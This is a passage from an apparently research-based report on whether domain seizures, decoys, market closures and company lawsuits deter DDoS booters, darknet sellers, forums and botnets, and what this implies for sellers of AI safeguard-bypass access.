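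### Forty-nine domains, then thirteen

The next large operation began on December 14, 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On May 5, 2023, it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Police also arrested several alleged operators and bought search adverts warning that the attacks are illegal, so the results can't be attributed to the seizures alone.

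Vu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2018 study, helped the police prepare. They monitored booters every week, tested whether the sites worked and ranked them by size. They also hosted the page that visitors to seized sites saw, which gave them a log of 20.7 million requests. Helping to plan the operation gave them a reason to find that it worked, but most of what they reported was how little changed.

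Before the December seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up decoy websites that looked like ordinary booters, expecting customers to arrive once their usual sites were gone. People who registered saw a warning instead of a service, and officers visited a few of them in person. The NCA wanted customers to doubt any new site they found. It made the scheme public in March 2023.

The decoys received 7,001 visits over about two months. On December 30, their busiest day, they had 1,234, roughly a third as many as all the December booters' old and new domains together. Visits then fell sharply, and after about a week the decoys were mostly inactive. Members of Hack Forums warned each other to avoid fake booters. The NCA wanted to create this distrust, but nobody has measured how many purchases it prevented. Because the decoys ran alongside the seizures, the attack counts can't be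 used to isolate their effect.

### Which sites came back

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned, half of them within 42 hours. Most of the returning December sites changed only the ending of their address. Several operators gave customers extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

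Operators also set up sites faster. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours in December to two in May. Some also moved away from American companies. In December, 88% of the seized domains had been registered in the United States, compared with 69% in May, although the May figure is nine domains out of 13.

Every booter returned in May, but this does not show that seizures had stopped working, because nine of the 11 operators had already lost a domain and decided to continue. The May seizures therefore mostly hit people who had shown that they were hard to discourage. The December seizures are more informative, since 23 of the 48 booters never came back under their own names. Two of those operators openly gave up and offered their software for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The day after the seizures, one message in a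 booter's Telegram channel called the business risky and unsustainable and linked to news of the FBI's action.

The other 21 gave no explanation. Some may have been afraid, and some may have decided that a small business was not worth rebuilding. Others could have reopened under a completely different name, which the researchers would have counted as leaving. Several booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the seizures, and a few of the 23 would probably have closed anyway, as some unofficial AI services did without any lawsuit.

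Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures push out the less committed operators, as Becker's model would predict. If so, each round of seizures should remove fewer sellers than the last, unless newcomers who are easier to discourage have replaced those who left.

### How far the attacks fell

To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the weeks after an event with what earlier weeks would predict. Their model has this form:

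log(expected attacks in a week) = starting level + trend + season + d × S

S is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks, and d measures that effect. If d is −0.5, the expected count is multiplied by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, so there were about 39% fewer attacks than the trend and season predicted. The method, negative binomial regression, accounts for attacks coming in bursts. A simpler method would treat ordinary swings as evidence of an effect.

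The team fitted the model to four sets of counts covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from the honeypot networks Hopscotch and AmpPot, one from NETSCOUT, whose customers share alerts about attacks on their networks, and one from the booters' own totals. The table shows the model's results as percentages. Its last column gives the estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no large seizure.

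| Source of the counts | Drop in weekly attacks after December 2022 | Model's estimate (95% range) | Estimate for Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 44% | 39% fewer (3% to 62%) | 37% fewer |
| AmpPot | 50% | 43% fewer (13% to 63%) | 24% more, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, amplification-type traffic | 30% | 16% fewer (4% to 26%) | 18% fewer |
| Booters' own totals | 18% | 13% fewer (5% to 20%) | 9% fewer, not significant |

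Vu and colleagues summarise the drop as 20–40%. All four sources show a statistically significant drop, and because they collect their data in different ways, this is good evidence that the drop was real. The significant drop was limited to the type of traffic that booters most often use. NETSCOUT's count of other attacks fell from about 300,000 a week to 240,000, but the effect was not significant in the model.

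The last column shows that in two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, without any large seizure, as they did at Christmas 2022, which makes the seizures look less effective. The data include only these two Christmases, too few to estimate a normal holiday decline well. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate probably combines the effect of the seizures with the usual holiday decline, and they treat it as an upper limit. They also chose the length of the affected period partly by testing which dates fitted best, which tends to make an effect look larger.

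Kristoff, a member of the team, describes the same problem in NETSCOUT's data in *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown*. Attacks on one large American internet provider and one large European hosting company dropped suddenly around the day of the seizures. The average number of attacks using one common protocol was 40% lower afterwards. But they had also fallen a year earlier, though gradually, so Kristoff called the global decrease only "probable". The suddenness of the 2022 drop is the best reason to think that the seizures caused some of it.

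Whatever its exact size, the effect lasted only about six weeks. Attack numbers had recovered by early February 2023, and the Hopscotch count went above its earlier level. Vu and colleagues say the 2018 effect lasted about as long, although Collier and colleagues put it at ten weeks.

The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources. Three estimates were close to zero or positive. AmpPot's was 33% fewer attacks, with a range from 58% fewer to 9% more, so a real drop is possible in that source. The May operation was also much smaller. These results and the quick return of all 11 booters suggest that it achieved very little.

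### Fewer visitors, as many attacks

Before December 2022, the booter sites that the FBI later seized had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, according to estimates by Similarweb, a web-analytics company. Their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues report that returning sites lost 80–90% of their traffic and never regained it.

That comparison overstates how much traffic each returning site lost, because it covers 49 old domains but only 31 new ones. Visits per domain fell by about 65%, from roughly 450 a day to 160, which is still a heavy loss for a business that was offline for less than a day. The May seizures cut traffic to the replacements by another 70%, but traffic recovered in two weeks, probably because the remaining visitors were determined enough to look for a new address.

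Visits to the warning page offer some idea of where the others went. About 75% of visitors, counted by internet address, tried only one seized site, 25% tried at least two, and 0.9% tried more than ten. So at least a quarter already knew more than one booter, and some went straight from one to the next. A website that ranked booters had closed after the December seizures, and booters largely disappeared from search results, so customers who knew only one would have had trouble finding another.

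*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the visitors as young and inexperienced. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies or similar services that hide a user's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Such people may be easier to scare off than professional criminals, which could explain why so many left.

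Yet the attacks came back. The simplest explanation is that the researchers measured visits to the seized sites, their replacements and the decoys, but not to rival booters. Two booters that together accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures. New small booters also opened, and their combined sales seem to have made up most of the loss. Customers who moved to one of these would drop out of the visitor figures, but their attacks would still be counted.

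Visitor counts and attack counts also reflect different groups of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booter has 80 casual customers who launch one attack a week and 20 heavy users who launch 16 each, for a total of 400. If every casual customer quits, the site loses 80% of its customers but only 20% of its attacks. If the heavy users then go from 16 attacks a week to 20, the total returns to 400. Some of the real recovery might have happened this way, though the published data do not show how many attacks each customer made.

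Large booters let other sellers, who run their own shops, order attacks automatically through software instead of visiting a website. The ten largest suppliers received 97% of the automated orders that reached the seized domains. Such orders fell by about 80% within a week of the December seizures, presumably because resellers connected their software to other suppliers. But one customer's program, probably a reseller's, kept sending hundreds of orders a day to an address that no longer worked for more than a month after the seizure.

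Attackers may also have switched to methods that did not depend on booters. Vu and colleagues mention both this possibility and new booters, but do not claim to know how much each contributed. Either way, the drop in visitors would have been a misleading measure of success, because the seized businesses had suffered but the number of victims was almost back to normal.

The seizures seemed to change how this community thought about risk. Five years earlier, Hack Forums members mostly mocked the skill of the British police. After the 2022 operation, a few posts expressed fear of arrest, and the belief that booters are legal had become much rarer. In the booters' own Telegram channels, messages fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. But this greater fear was not enough to keep the total number of attacks down.

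### Seizures since 2024

Police have continued with larger operations. CyberScoop reported that in December 2024, agencies from 15 countries shut down 27 sites, arrested three administrators and identified 300 users. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that in May 2025, American agencies seized nine domains and police arrested four people. In April 2026, police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warning letters and emails, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*.

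Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of these actions comparable to the study of 2022 and 2023. Vercara, a company that protects websites, counted 3,102 attacks in December 2024, 36% fewer than in November, and its *Infrastructure Trends and Traffic Insights* gives the police operation as the likely reason. But the count covers only attacks that Vercara detected, and it is not compared with earlier Decembers. Two of the four sources in the 2022 study showed drops of 18% and 37% in a December without a seizure, so Vercara's drop may be mostly seasonal.

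Longer-term totals show no clear decline. The counts that NETSCOUT gave Vu and colleagues average about 8.2 million attacks per half-year between 2021 and 2023. NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report 1H 2025* (2025) counts 8.06 million worldwide in the first half of 2025. Its *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025* gives more than 8 million for the second half and describes booters as easier to use than before. NETSCOUT may not have counted attacks the same way throughout, and the totals include many attacks unrelated to booters. They don't show what would have happened without the seizures, but they make a large, lasting effect on the total unlikely.

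The Justice Department seized a domain connected to the booter NightmareStresser in 2022, but the service carried on. NightmareStresser reportedly had more than 550,000 users and charged between €25 and €19,999 when the department seized its site again in September 2026 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested this time. *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (Alaska Native News, 2026) reprints the department's description of the service as one of the longest-running in the world.

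### What carries over to sellers of AI access

DDoS-for-hire services and AI bypass services are resold in similar ways. A few large booters supplied most of the smaller ones, much as a few AI models underlie most bypass services, and relays also resell access to other sellers. When Webstresser closed, shops that relied on it closed too. An action against a large relay or a major supplier of stolen keys could therefore affect many sellers whom no plaintiff has identified.

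Bypass sellers also depend on customers being able to find and trust them. The booters that returned under the same names, often with the same software, still lost most of their visitors. A seized relay might similarly lose customers, especially those who found it by searching. Developers who have put a relay's address into their own code might be more likely to stay, because they need only change one line when the seller announces a new address. Fraud has already given buyers of AI access reason to be wary, so a decoy site might add less distrust than it did among booter customers.

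Booter operators and sellers of AI bypass tools both need domains and hosting, which they can replace quickly. After the December 2022 seizures, some booter operators moved to registrars outside the United States. The FBI had already had to leave one booter to local police because its domains and hosting were abroad. Bypass sellers who follow court cases could also move to foreign registrars.

If bypass sellers behave like booter operators, the effect of Microsoft's action on the total trade would probably have lasted weeks at most, and it might have been too small to detect. The FBI seized 49 booter domains at once, with arrests on the same day, and there were fewer attacks for about six weeks. After the closure of Webstresser, a single large service, there were fewer attacks for three weeks, and that case also involved arrests. Microsoft seized one website, and nobody has reported an arrest.

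Some differences favour the AI companies. Booters send their traffic through thousands of badly configured machines whose owners often do not know or care, and seizing a website does not fix those machines. A seller of access to a commercial model depends on the provider, which can cancel stolen keys or change its filters without a court order, so a seller who comes back within a day may find that the product no longer works. This part of the AI trade might therefore recover more slowly than booter attacks did.

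The other differences make deterrence harder to achieve or measure. Outsiders can record DDoS attacks with honeypots without anyone's permission, but only AI providers can count bypassed safeguards, and they do not publish weekly totals. Decoy AI servers like Pillar Security's might give researchers similar data if someone ran the same ones for several years, though they would miss sellers who get their accounts in other ways.

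A teenager whose booter closes would also struggle to build one, because that takes technical skill and a supply of machines, whereas a buyer of AI access can switch to a downloaded model. The honeypots recorded booter attacks no matter which site sold them, so Vu and colleagues could tell that activity had recovered even though the seized sites had not. Honeypots would not record the output of a downloaded model.

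## Where sellers go when a market or forum closes

Counts of booter attacks show that the trade recovered after the seizures, but not whether old sellers reopened under other names or new ones took over their customers. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference on darknet markets, which are websites on the anonymity network Tor where independent sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods for cryptocurrency. Each seller has a username and usually a public encryption key, so researchers can look for the same name or key elsewhere after a market closes.

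### Operation Onymous

In November 2014, police in the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed several darknet markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, studied three of the closed markets and two large ones that the police did not close, Agora and Evolution. They listed the sellers active in the five weeks before the operation and looked for them on Agora and Evolution afterwards, matching usernames and checking near-identical spellings by hand.

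| Where the seller had been active | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

More than nine in ten sellers from the first group had not reappeared under a recognisable name after three months. They may have quit, sold offline, moved to a market outside the study or taken a new name, and the researchers could not tell which. The number of new sellers on Agora and Evolution fell for about two months, so it seems unlikely that many of the missing sellers moved there under new names, unless a sharp drop in real newcomers hid their arrival.

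Sellers who also had a shop on a surviving market had similar reasons to fear arrest, because they too had accounts on the servers that police seized. Yet 89% of them carried on. They already had customers and ratings on the surviving market, whereas the first group had to start from nothing. Sellers with two shops were probably also more committed, but the gap still suggests that losing a reputation stopped many sellers whom fear alone would not have stopped.

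At first, the operation also reduced the number of sellers and sales on Agora and Evolution, which had not been closed. But the number of active sellers had almost recovered within about a month, and after two months sales were about twice their level before the operation. Prices did not rise, so the remaining sellers apparently did not charge more for the risk. Buyers moved their purchases to fewer sellers, presumably ones they already trusted. The researchers had only patchy copies of the markets' pages, so they relied on long-term trends instead of a formal before-and-after test.

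Van Buskirk, Bruno and colleagues (2017) studied 39 online drug markets in *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*. They found 627 fewer sellers after Operation Onymous, a police operation, and 910 fewer after Evolution, a large market, closed without police action. A large drop in sellers after a closure is therefore weak evidence that they feared punishment.

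### Operation Bayonet

In early July 2017 the FBI took down AlphaBay, a much larger market, and at first kept quiet about it. Many users moved to a rival, Hansa. Dutch police had secretly taken Hansa over and ran it for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read details such as customers' addresses. On July 20 they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

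van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at who then went to Dream Market, which became the largest market. Before July it had gained about 20 users a day. Afterwards it gained more than 60, and on some days 180. The researchers took the 220 sellers who joined in July and August and looked them up in Grams, a search engine that linked accounts on different markets through usernames and keys.

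| Where the new Dream Market sellers came from | Share of 220 |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| No traceable past | 40% |

Of the 131 sellers with a traceable past, 66% had made no noticeable effort to hide it. Another 20% had changed their key, 8% their username and 6% both. The researchers recognised some of the sellers who changed both only because those sellers had made mistakes, such as registering the new key with an old email address. Others may have changed both without being recognised, and would be among the 40% with no traceable past.

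These shares measure something different from the figures for Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni measured how many sellers from closed markets had turned up elsewhere, while van Wegberg and Verburgh measured where newly arrived sellers had come from. AlphaBay had over 40,000 sellers, according to the US Attorney General, so van Wegberg and Verburgh's study does not show what most of them did.

The timing is better evidence that Bayonet was unusual. Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving soon after it closed, as sellers had after earlier closures. Once the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, almost no more sellers arrived from there, and the number of sellers with no traceable past grew. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier count by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, found that no new sellers registered on July 22 and 23.

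The researchers do not report how many sellers with no known history joined Dream Market in a normal month, and some of the 40% were surely real newcomers. Hansa was also a small market before AlphaBay closed, so few of its sellers would have moved anyway. The data end after a few weeks. Dream Market's membership nearly doubled in 2017, so Bayonet did not scare everybody away.

### When a good name becomes a liability

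Darknet buyers cannot take a seller to court if nothing arrives, so they choose sellers by their ratings. After an ordinary closure, a seller can open a shop elsewhere, show the same PGP key and win back old customers. After Hansa closed, police could use that key to link the new shop to weeks of the seller's orders and messages. Sellers had to either keep a name that police might know or give up the customers who came with it.

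Starting again under a new name can be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established seller earns $3,000 a month, while a new seller earns $500 at first and needs a year of steady growth to reach the same income. Changing names then costs the established seller about $15,000 in lost income. That is more than the $10,000 the plaintiff in the earlier example could collect from a reseller abroad, and the seller loses it without any court enforcement.

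In Becker's terms, Bayonet raised the probability of punishment for sellers who kept their names and lowered the expected income of sellers who changed them. An ordinary closure doesn't raise that risk or lower that income for long if sellers can easily prove who they are. Bayonet also gave buyers and sellers reason to suspect that the next market was a police trap, much as the decoy booters did later. Both effects depended on the police telling people what they had done.

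In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini examined two Reddit forums about darknet markets. The number of posts rose from 10,122 to 15,523 in the week after the FBI's role in closing AlphaBay became known. There was no comparable rise after a 2016 operation in which police mostly warned suspected users. They concluded that the AlphaBay operation, Bayonet, had the greater impact. But people can talk a lot about an operation and keep trading, and nobody knows how many of those who posted were sellers.

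### How sellers choose the next market

The Swedish drug market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed in October 2021, with its administrators citing unspecified security reasons. Flugsvamp 4.0 opened three days later. Sellers had moved to new versions of the market before, and the value of its trade grew almost sixfold between 2015 and 2021 even though police repeatedly disrupted earlier versions. But rumours of fraud circulated about Flugsvamp 4.0, and the sellers rejected it.

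*Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (Waldner and Moeller, 2024) followed 83 sellers who moved to Archetyp, a market run from Germany. Sellers with more daily sales tended to arrive earlier, and forum posts supported the idea that others followed them. The forum posts are important evidence because the sales figures came from Archetyp, so some early sellers may have sold more because they arrived first and faced less competition.

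If smaller sellers copy larger ones, action against a few leaders could affect many others. That would fit the findings of INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* (2023), which reports a 39% fall in transactions after arrests of large American dealers.

*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* (Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, 2022) tracked 979 names used by sellers of goods such as bank accounts, card numbers and forged documents. It covered 17 markets for about twelve weeks around January 11, 2021, when European police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest. It counted a connection from one market to another when a seller moved there or opened an additional shop there. Sellers made 95 of the 272 possible connections in the month before the seizure and 122 in the month after.

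Ouellet and colleagues then tested what predicted the size of these flows, using a model that included the number of sellers on each market, changes in prices and the flow between the same two markets in the previous four weeks. Earlier flows predicted later ones both before and after the seizure. Each one-unit increase in the model's measure of earlier flow went with nearly twice the expected later flow before the seizure (a coefficient of 0.67 on a log scale) and about 40% more after it (0.34).

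The researchers expected sellers to rely more on familiar routes after the seizure but found no sign of this. The second coefficient is weaker, so sellers may have relied on those routes less, but the difference between the two coefficients is small enough to be chance. The researchers' software had not fully copied DarkMarket's pages in the three weeks before the seizure, so they may have missed some earlier movement. This could explain part of the increase from 95 to 122 connections.

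Even so, the routes were fairly predictable, and police can use that. The Bayonet plan relied on police correctly guessing that AlphaBay's users would move to Hansa. But sellers can also plan for closures. One seller told Ouellet and colleagues that they had "plenty of backup storefronts already active". The researchers contacted 360 sellers and completed only one full interview and one partial one, so this account can't be treated as typical. It does fit the Onymous figures, in which the sellers who carried on were those who already had a second shop.

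Since then, sellers have been able to take their reputations with them more easily. Archetyp encouraged sellers arriving from other markets to post messages signed with their old encryption keys, so buyers could confirm they were the same people. When police closed Archetyp in June 2025, its sellers were back on forums within hours with proof of identity, according to Fares, writing for the Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime. Many moved to two other markets.

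The move did not go smoothly. Swindlers opened a fake "Archetyp V2" within 48 hours and impersonated well-known sellers. Abacus, one of the two markets, struggled with the new arrivals and disappeared within weeks, and many users believed its administrators had stolen their money. Fares does not report how many sellers returned or how much they sold. But the speed of the return suggests that an ordinary closure now disrupts established sellers less than it did in 2014, when most sellers on closed markets did not reappear under their old names.

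### Kiwi Farms: companies withdraw service

Forums also store their members' reputations, which their operators can restore from a copy of the database. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members have harassed people they dislike and published their personal details. Kiwi Farms is not a market, but it is a useful comparison with civil takedowns because several companies tried to take it offline in 2022 without a court order.

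After a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum Kiwi Farms from denial-of-service attacks on September 3. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Other companies also withdrew their services, and some large internet carriers refused to carry the forum's traffic. Kiwi Farms was completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. Each time its owner found another way to bring it back online, and it ended up with a hosting company the owner had founded.

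By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen to about half their earlier levels. About 87% of casual members had left, but half of the core members, the 9% who wrote 80% of the posts before the disruption, stayed. The forum also gained almost 1,500 new members, perhaps because the campaign had made it better known. The day after Cloudflare withdrew, traffic to the forum's web addresses doubled.

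Kiwi Farms members used Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it reopened. The researchers found no significant move to its main rival, so almost all the movement was between the forum's own channels and addresses. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, while the owner kept working to restore the site.

The forum's activity halved, a bigger effect than most of the booter seizures had, and the drop lasted at least until the end of the year. But Vu and colleagues add that activity returned to its old level sometime after their study period. They have no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were any safer. They doubt that court orders against one service provider after another would be very effective unless someone also stops the key people who maintain the site.

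### BreachForums and its successors

BreachForums, the stolen-data forum where Sophos found many ChatGPT accounts for sale, was one of three forums that, according to Vu and colleagues, emerged after the FBI seized RaidForums in 2022. The FBI later took down BreachForums too, and other people have revived it repeatedly. By late 2026 several revivals and copies were competing with rivals such as DarkForums and a new RaidForums.

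*Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) summarises two years of data from the security company Check Point. New forums could copy the old branding, but they did not inherit the administrators, members' histories or established relationships. Members often couldn't tell who was running a revived forum. Activity spread across several forums, though similar changes in posting do not prove that particular people moved from one to another.

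The trade in stolen data does not seem to have shrunk. Check Point observed an average of 273 breaches and leaks a month before April 2025 and 315 a month from then on. The company sees only some breaches and leaks, and the figures do not show that closing forums caused the increase, but they are hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect.

After police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum, posts from people selling access to hacked networks fell from 471 a week to 339 across the forums that Check Point watched. The suspect is accused of earning more than €7 million from an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. XSS has since returned "with diminished trust", according to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026).

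That is a 28% fall, and losing a trusted middleman is a plausible reason for it. But Check Point could not tell whether the sellers had stopped or moved their deals into private chats. The figure also compares simple averages from before and after the seizure, without adjusting for earlier trends.

Rivals can also damage a revived forum. In December 2026 a competitor published data from a recent version of BreachForums, including private messages, usernames and 711,000 email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach*. Some addresses belonged to members and others to people whose data members had posted. *BreachForums cybercrime site hacked, attackers leak 711,000 email addresses* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a continuing fight for prestige between BreachForums and a rival called Breached.

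Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, reports a finding that someone copied the data months earlier, on August 11, while a new administrator was taking over. If so, the change of management that kept the forum alive also exposed its members. They now have the same problem as Hansa's sellers, because the names they built their reputations under also lead to messages anyone can read. The number who have left is unknown.

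### Would closures cost bypass sellers as much?

In these cases, closures did the most damage when sellers could not easily rebuild trust. After Onymous, most sellers who were known only on the closed markets stopped appearing under their old names. After Bayonet, some sellers apparently gave up reputations they could have kept. Closures did less damage to sellers who had a second shop or a signed proof of identity, and Kiwi Farms could restore its members' accounts along with the site. No study has followed bypass sellers across a closure, so the table applies the pattern from these cases to the places where those sellers work.

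| Where the seller works | What customers rely on | What the seller loses if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Website | A known address and past service | Visitors who don't learn the new address |
| Chat channel | The seller's account and message history | The list of subscribers, unless there is a backup channel |
| Public code repository | The code, which they can inspect and run | Little, because other people have copies |
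| Private group | Invitations and personal contacts | A great deal, if members suspect an informer |

A domain seizure directly affects only the first row of the table. A seller who also has a Telegram channel can announce a new address there and keep most of their reputation, so the seizure resembles the closure of Archetyp more than that of Hansa.

Bypass sellers may also need less trust from buyers. A drug buyer has to give a delivery address and wait for a parcel, while a customer buying AI access can try it within seconds and often pays by the month. This makes it easier for an unknown seller to find customers. Unrelated sellers could use the WormGPT name to attract customers, whereas Flugsvamp's sellers rejected a successor that kept the old name.

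But a quick test does not protect buyers of AI access from every kind of fraud, because some relays supply a worse model than they advertise and some sellers deliver nothing. If buyers become warier, an honest reseller's reputation will be worth more, so the reseller will have more to lose when a channel closes. Fraud might therefore make enforcement more effective.

Taking down free code is probably the least effective action. A user who can inspect and run a program doesn't need to trust whoever posted it, so a new copy is almost as good as the old one. For instance, relay software with the same name as Storm-2139's alleged tool stayed popular after Microsoft sued.

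Private groups are the most vulnerable to a loss of trust. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 most resembles Operation Bayonet in its monitoring of the group's channels. A supplier who joins another group under the same nickname may link that group to Microsoft's evidence, while one who picks a new nickname has to persuade strangers to share keys.

The Dutch police ran Hansa for weeks and collected information about thousands of people, most of whom could not know whether they were in the records. Microsoft named only four people and showed a few messages, so a seller elsewhere had less reason to abandon a username. The police could also arrest sellers, while a seller abroad might expect only a civil suit from Microsoft.

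Researchers could track where sellers go after a seizure by listing their nicknames, payment details and support accounts beforehand, then looking for them after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, as Décary-Hétu and Giommoni did. They would need a second list of sellers whom nobody had targeted for comparison, because 19% of the sellers known only on the surviving drug markets had also disappeared after 12 weeks. They would also need access to private groups.

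## What company lawsuits against botnets and crime services achieved

Microsoft used the same kind of lawsuit against botnets and crime services for more than a decade before it sued over Storm-2139. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. The crime services sold things like fake accounts, password-stealing software and phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages), so, like bypass sellers, they needed paying customers. Several of these cases are old enough to show what the operators did after the first seizure.

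### Why control domains matter

Infected computers take instructions from the operator's control server, which most botnets find through a web address. The operator can move the server to another hosting company and point the same address at it, and the infected computers will still find it. If a court transfers the address to Microsoft, the computers contact Microsoft's machine instead and the operator can no longer reach them.

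The seizure has to cover every address at once. If the infected computers can still reach the operator through one address, the operator can send them a new list of addresses. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, give two examples of how hard this can be. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, and the companies fighting it had to register all of them in advance. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, bribed a registrar to give them back control of their domains.

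We expect a domain seizure to hurt a botnet operator more than a seller of bypass tools, because customers can check a Telegram channel to learn where the seller has gone and infected computers can't. Microsoft would therefore probably achieve less against a business like Storm-2139's than companies have achieved against botnets.

### What the court orders missed

Nadji and colleagues built a system that searches for addresses the plaintiff missed in a past takedown. It takes the addresses in the court order and uses lookup records from a large North American internet provider to find the servers they pointed to in the week before the takedown. It then finds every other address that pointed to those servers, and marks those that known malicious software had contacted and those with a bad reputation. It also runs samples of the malicious software in a laboratory while blocking their usual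 addresses, to see whether they try others.

The researchers then compared the traffic to these extra addresses with the traffic to the seized ones:

ratio = median daily lookups to the addresses the system found / median daily lookups to the seized addresses

A lookup is a request to find the server behind an address, so the number of lookups roughly reflects the number of infected computers. A ratio above 1 suggests that the plaintiff missed heavily used addresses. The researchers applied the test to three of Microsoft's civil cases, using the 14 days around each takedown.

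| Takedown | Ratio for addresses linked to known malicious software | Ratio for addresses with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The Kelihos takedown worked best. Lookups to the seized addresses stopped the same day, and lookups to a few other addresses the malware used stopped shortly afterwards. But new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. Infected computers could also pass instructions directly to each other, which may have helped the operators rebuild.

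The 3322.org case was the least successful. Microsoft took control of the whole domain and redirected the subdomains it considered malicious. Those received about 32,000 lookups a day, compared with about 440,000 for the addresses linked to known malicious software. Microsoft kept the other subdomains running on a more reliable service than before, although many of them were probably malicious too.

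The table's last column probably overstates what Microsoft missed, because a bad reputation and a shared server don't prove that an address belonged to the botnet. The study measured how complete each seizure was, but it covered too short a period to show how long the operators stayed away.

The researchers also tested 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. In 42 of them, the malicious software had no fallback beyond a limited list of addresses, so a plaintiff who seized the whole list could probably have ended the botnet. The tests covered only the software, though, and an operator who loses one network can infect new computers.

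Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, used a year of download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec to follow three operations that police and security companies had acted against in late 2015. The operators moved their activity elsewhere or carried on in what criminologists call defiance, where punishment provokes more offending. Ife and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of spam at internet providers, in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, about as long as the 2022 booter seizures reduced attacks.

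In that earlier study, takedowns that included a seizure had the most lasting effects. But Ife and colleagues list the seizure of servers and other assets separately from the redirection of domains, so the finding may apply more to police raids than to the orders companies usually get.

### Trickbot, Emotet and Lumma

Three of the best-known cases ended in a recovery, though at different speeds.

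| Target | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Trickbot | October 2020: Microsoft and its partners, under a US court order | Still spreading malicious software in November 2021 |
| Emotet | January 2021: police in several countries, with technical help from Microsoft | Returned in November 2021 |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025: Microsoft and the US Justice Department, about 2,300 domains | Attacks back at their usual level by June and July 2025 |

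Microsoft acted against Trickbot shortly before the American election and says this prevented possible ransomware attacks on voting systems. Nobody can check this claim, because the attacks might not have happened anyway. Trickbot's operators later helped Emotet return after a police operation by installing its new version on computers that Trickbot had infected. The police operation had kept Emotet away for about ten months, longer than the other two actions disrupted their targets, but it was not a civil suit, and the police took over the servers themselves.

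Lumma Stealer, also called LummaC2, is the password-stealing program whose administrators replaced two seized domains within a day. It is the best-documented of the three. Microsoft sued in a federal court in Georgia on May 13, 2025, according to its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. The company had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in about the previous two months.

On May 24 Lumma's main developer posted a statement on the forum XSS, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*. The developer confirmed the loss of almost 2,500 domains and wrote that police had twice remotely erased the main server's disks, including the backups. But police could not seize the server because it was in a country outside their reach, and the developer's team had regained access to it.

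Among Trend Micro's customers, the number of accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and had returned to normal by July. The operators had mostly stopped hiding their servers behind Cloudflare, an American company, and used Russian hosting companies more. They also moved from public forums to less visible channels. So the lawsuit changed how they worked and may have made them harder to catch, but it didn't much reduce the number of people they attacked.

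A larger fall came in September, and neither a company nor a prosecutor seems to have caused it. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* describes how someone, allegedly a competitor, published the passport numbers, bank details and social media profiles of five people who supposedly ran Lumma. Lumma's operators had also lost control of their Telegram accounts by September 17, so they had trouble reaching their customers. Many customers moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC.

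The exposure may have frightened the operators more than the lawsuit did, because if the details were right, anyone could now find them, including the police in their own country. But nobody has verified the names, and the loss of the Telegram accounts might by itself explain much of the fall.

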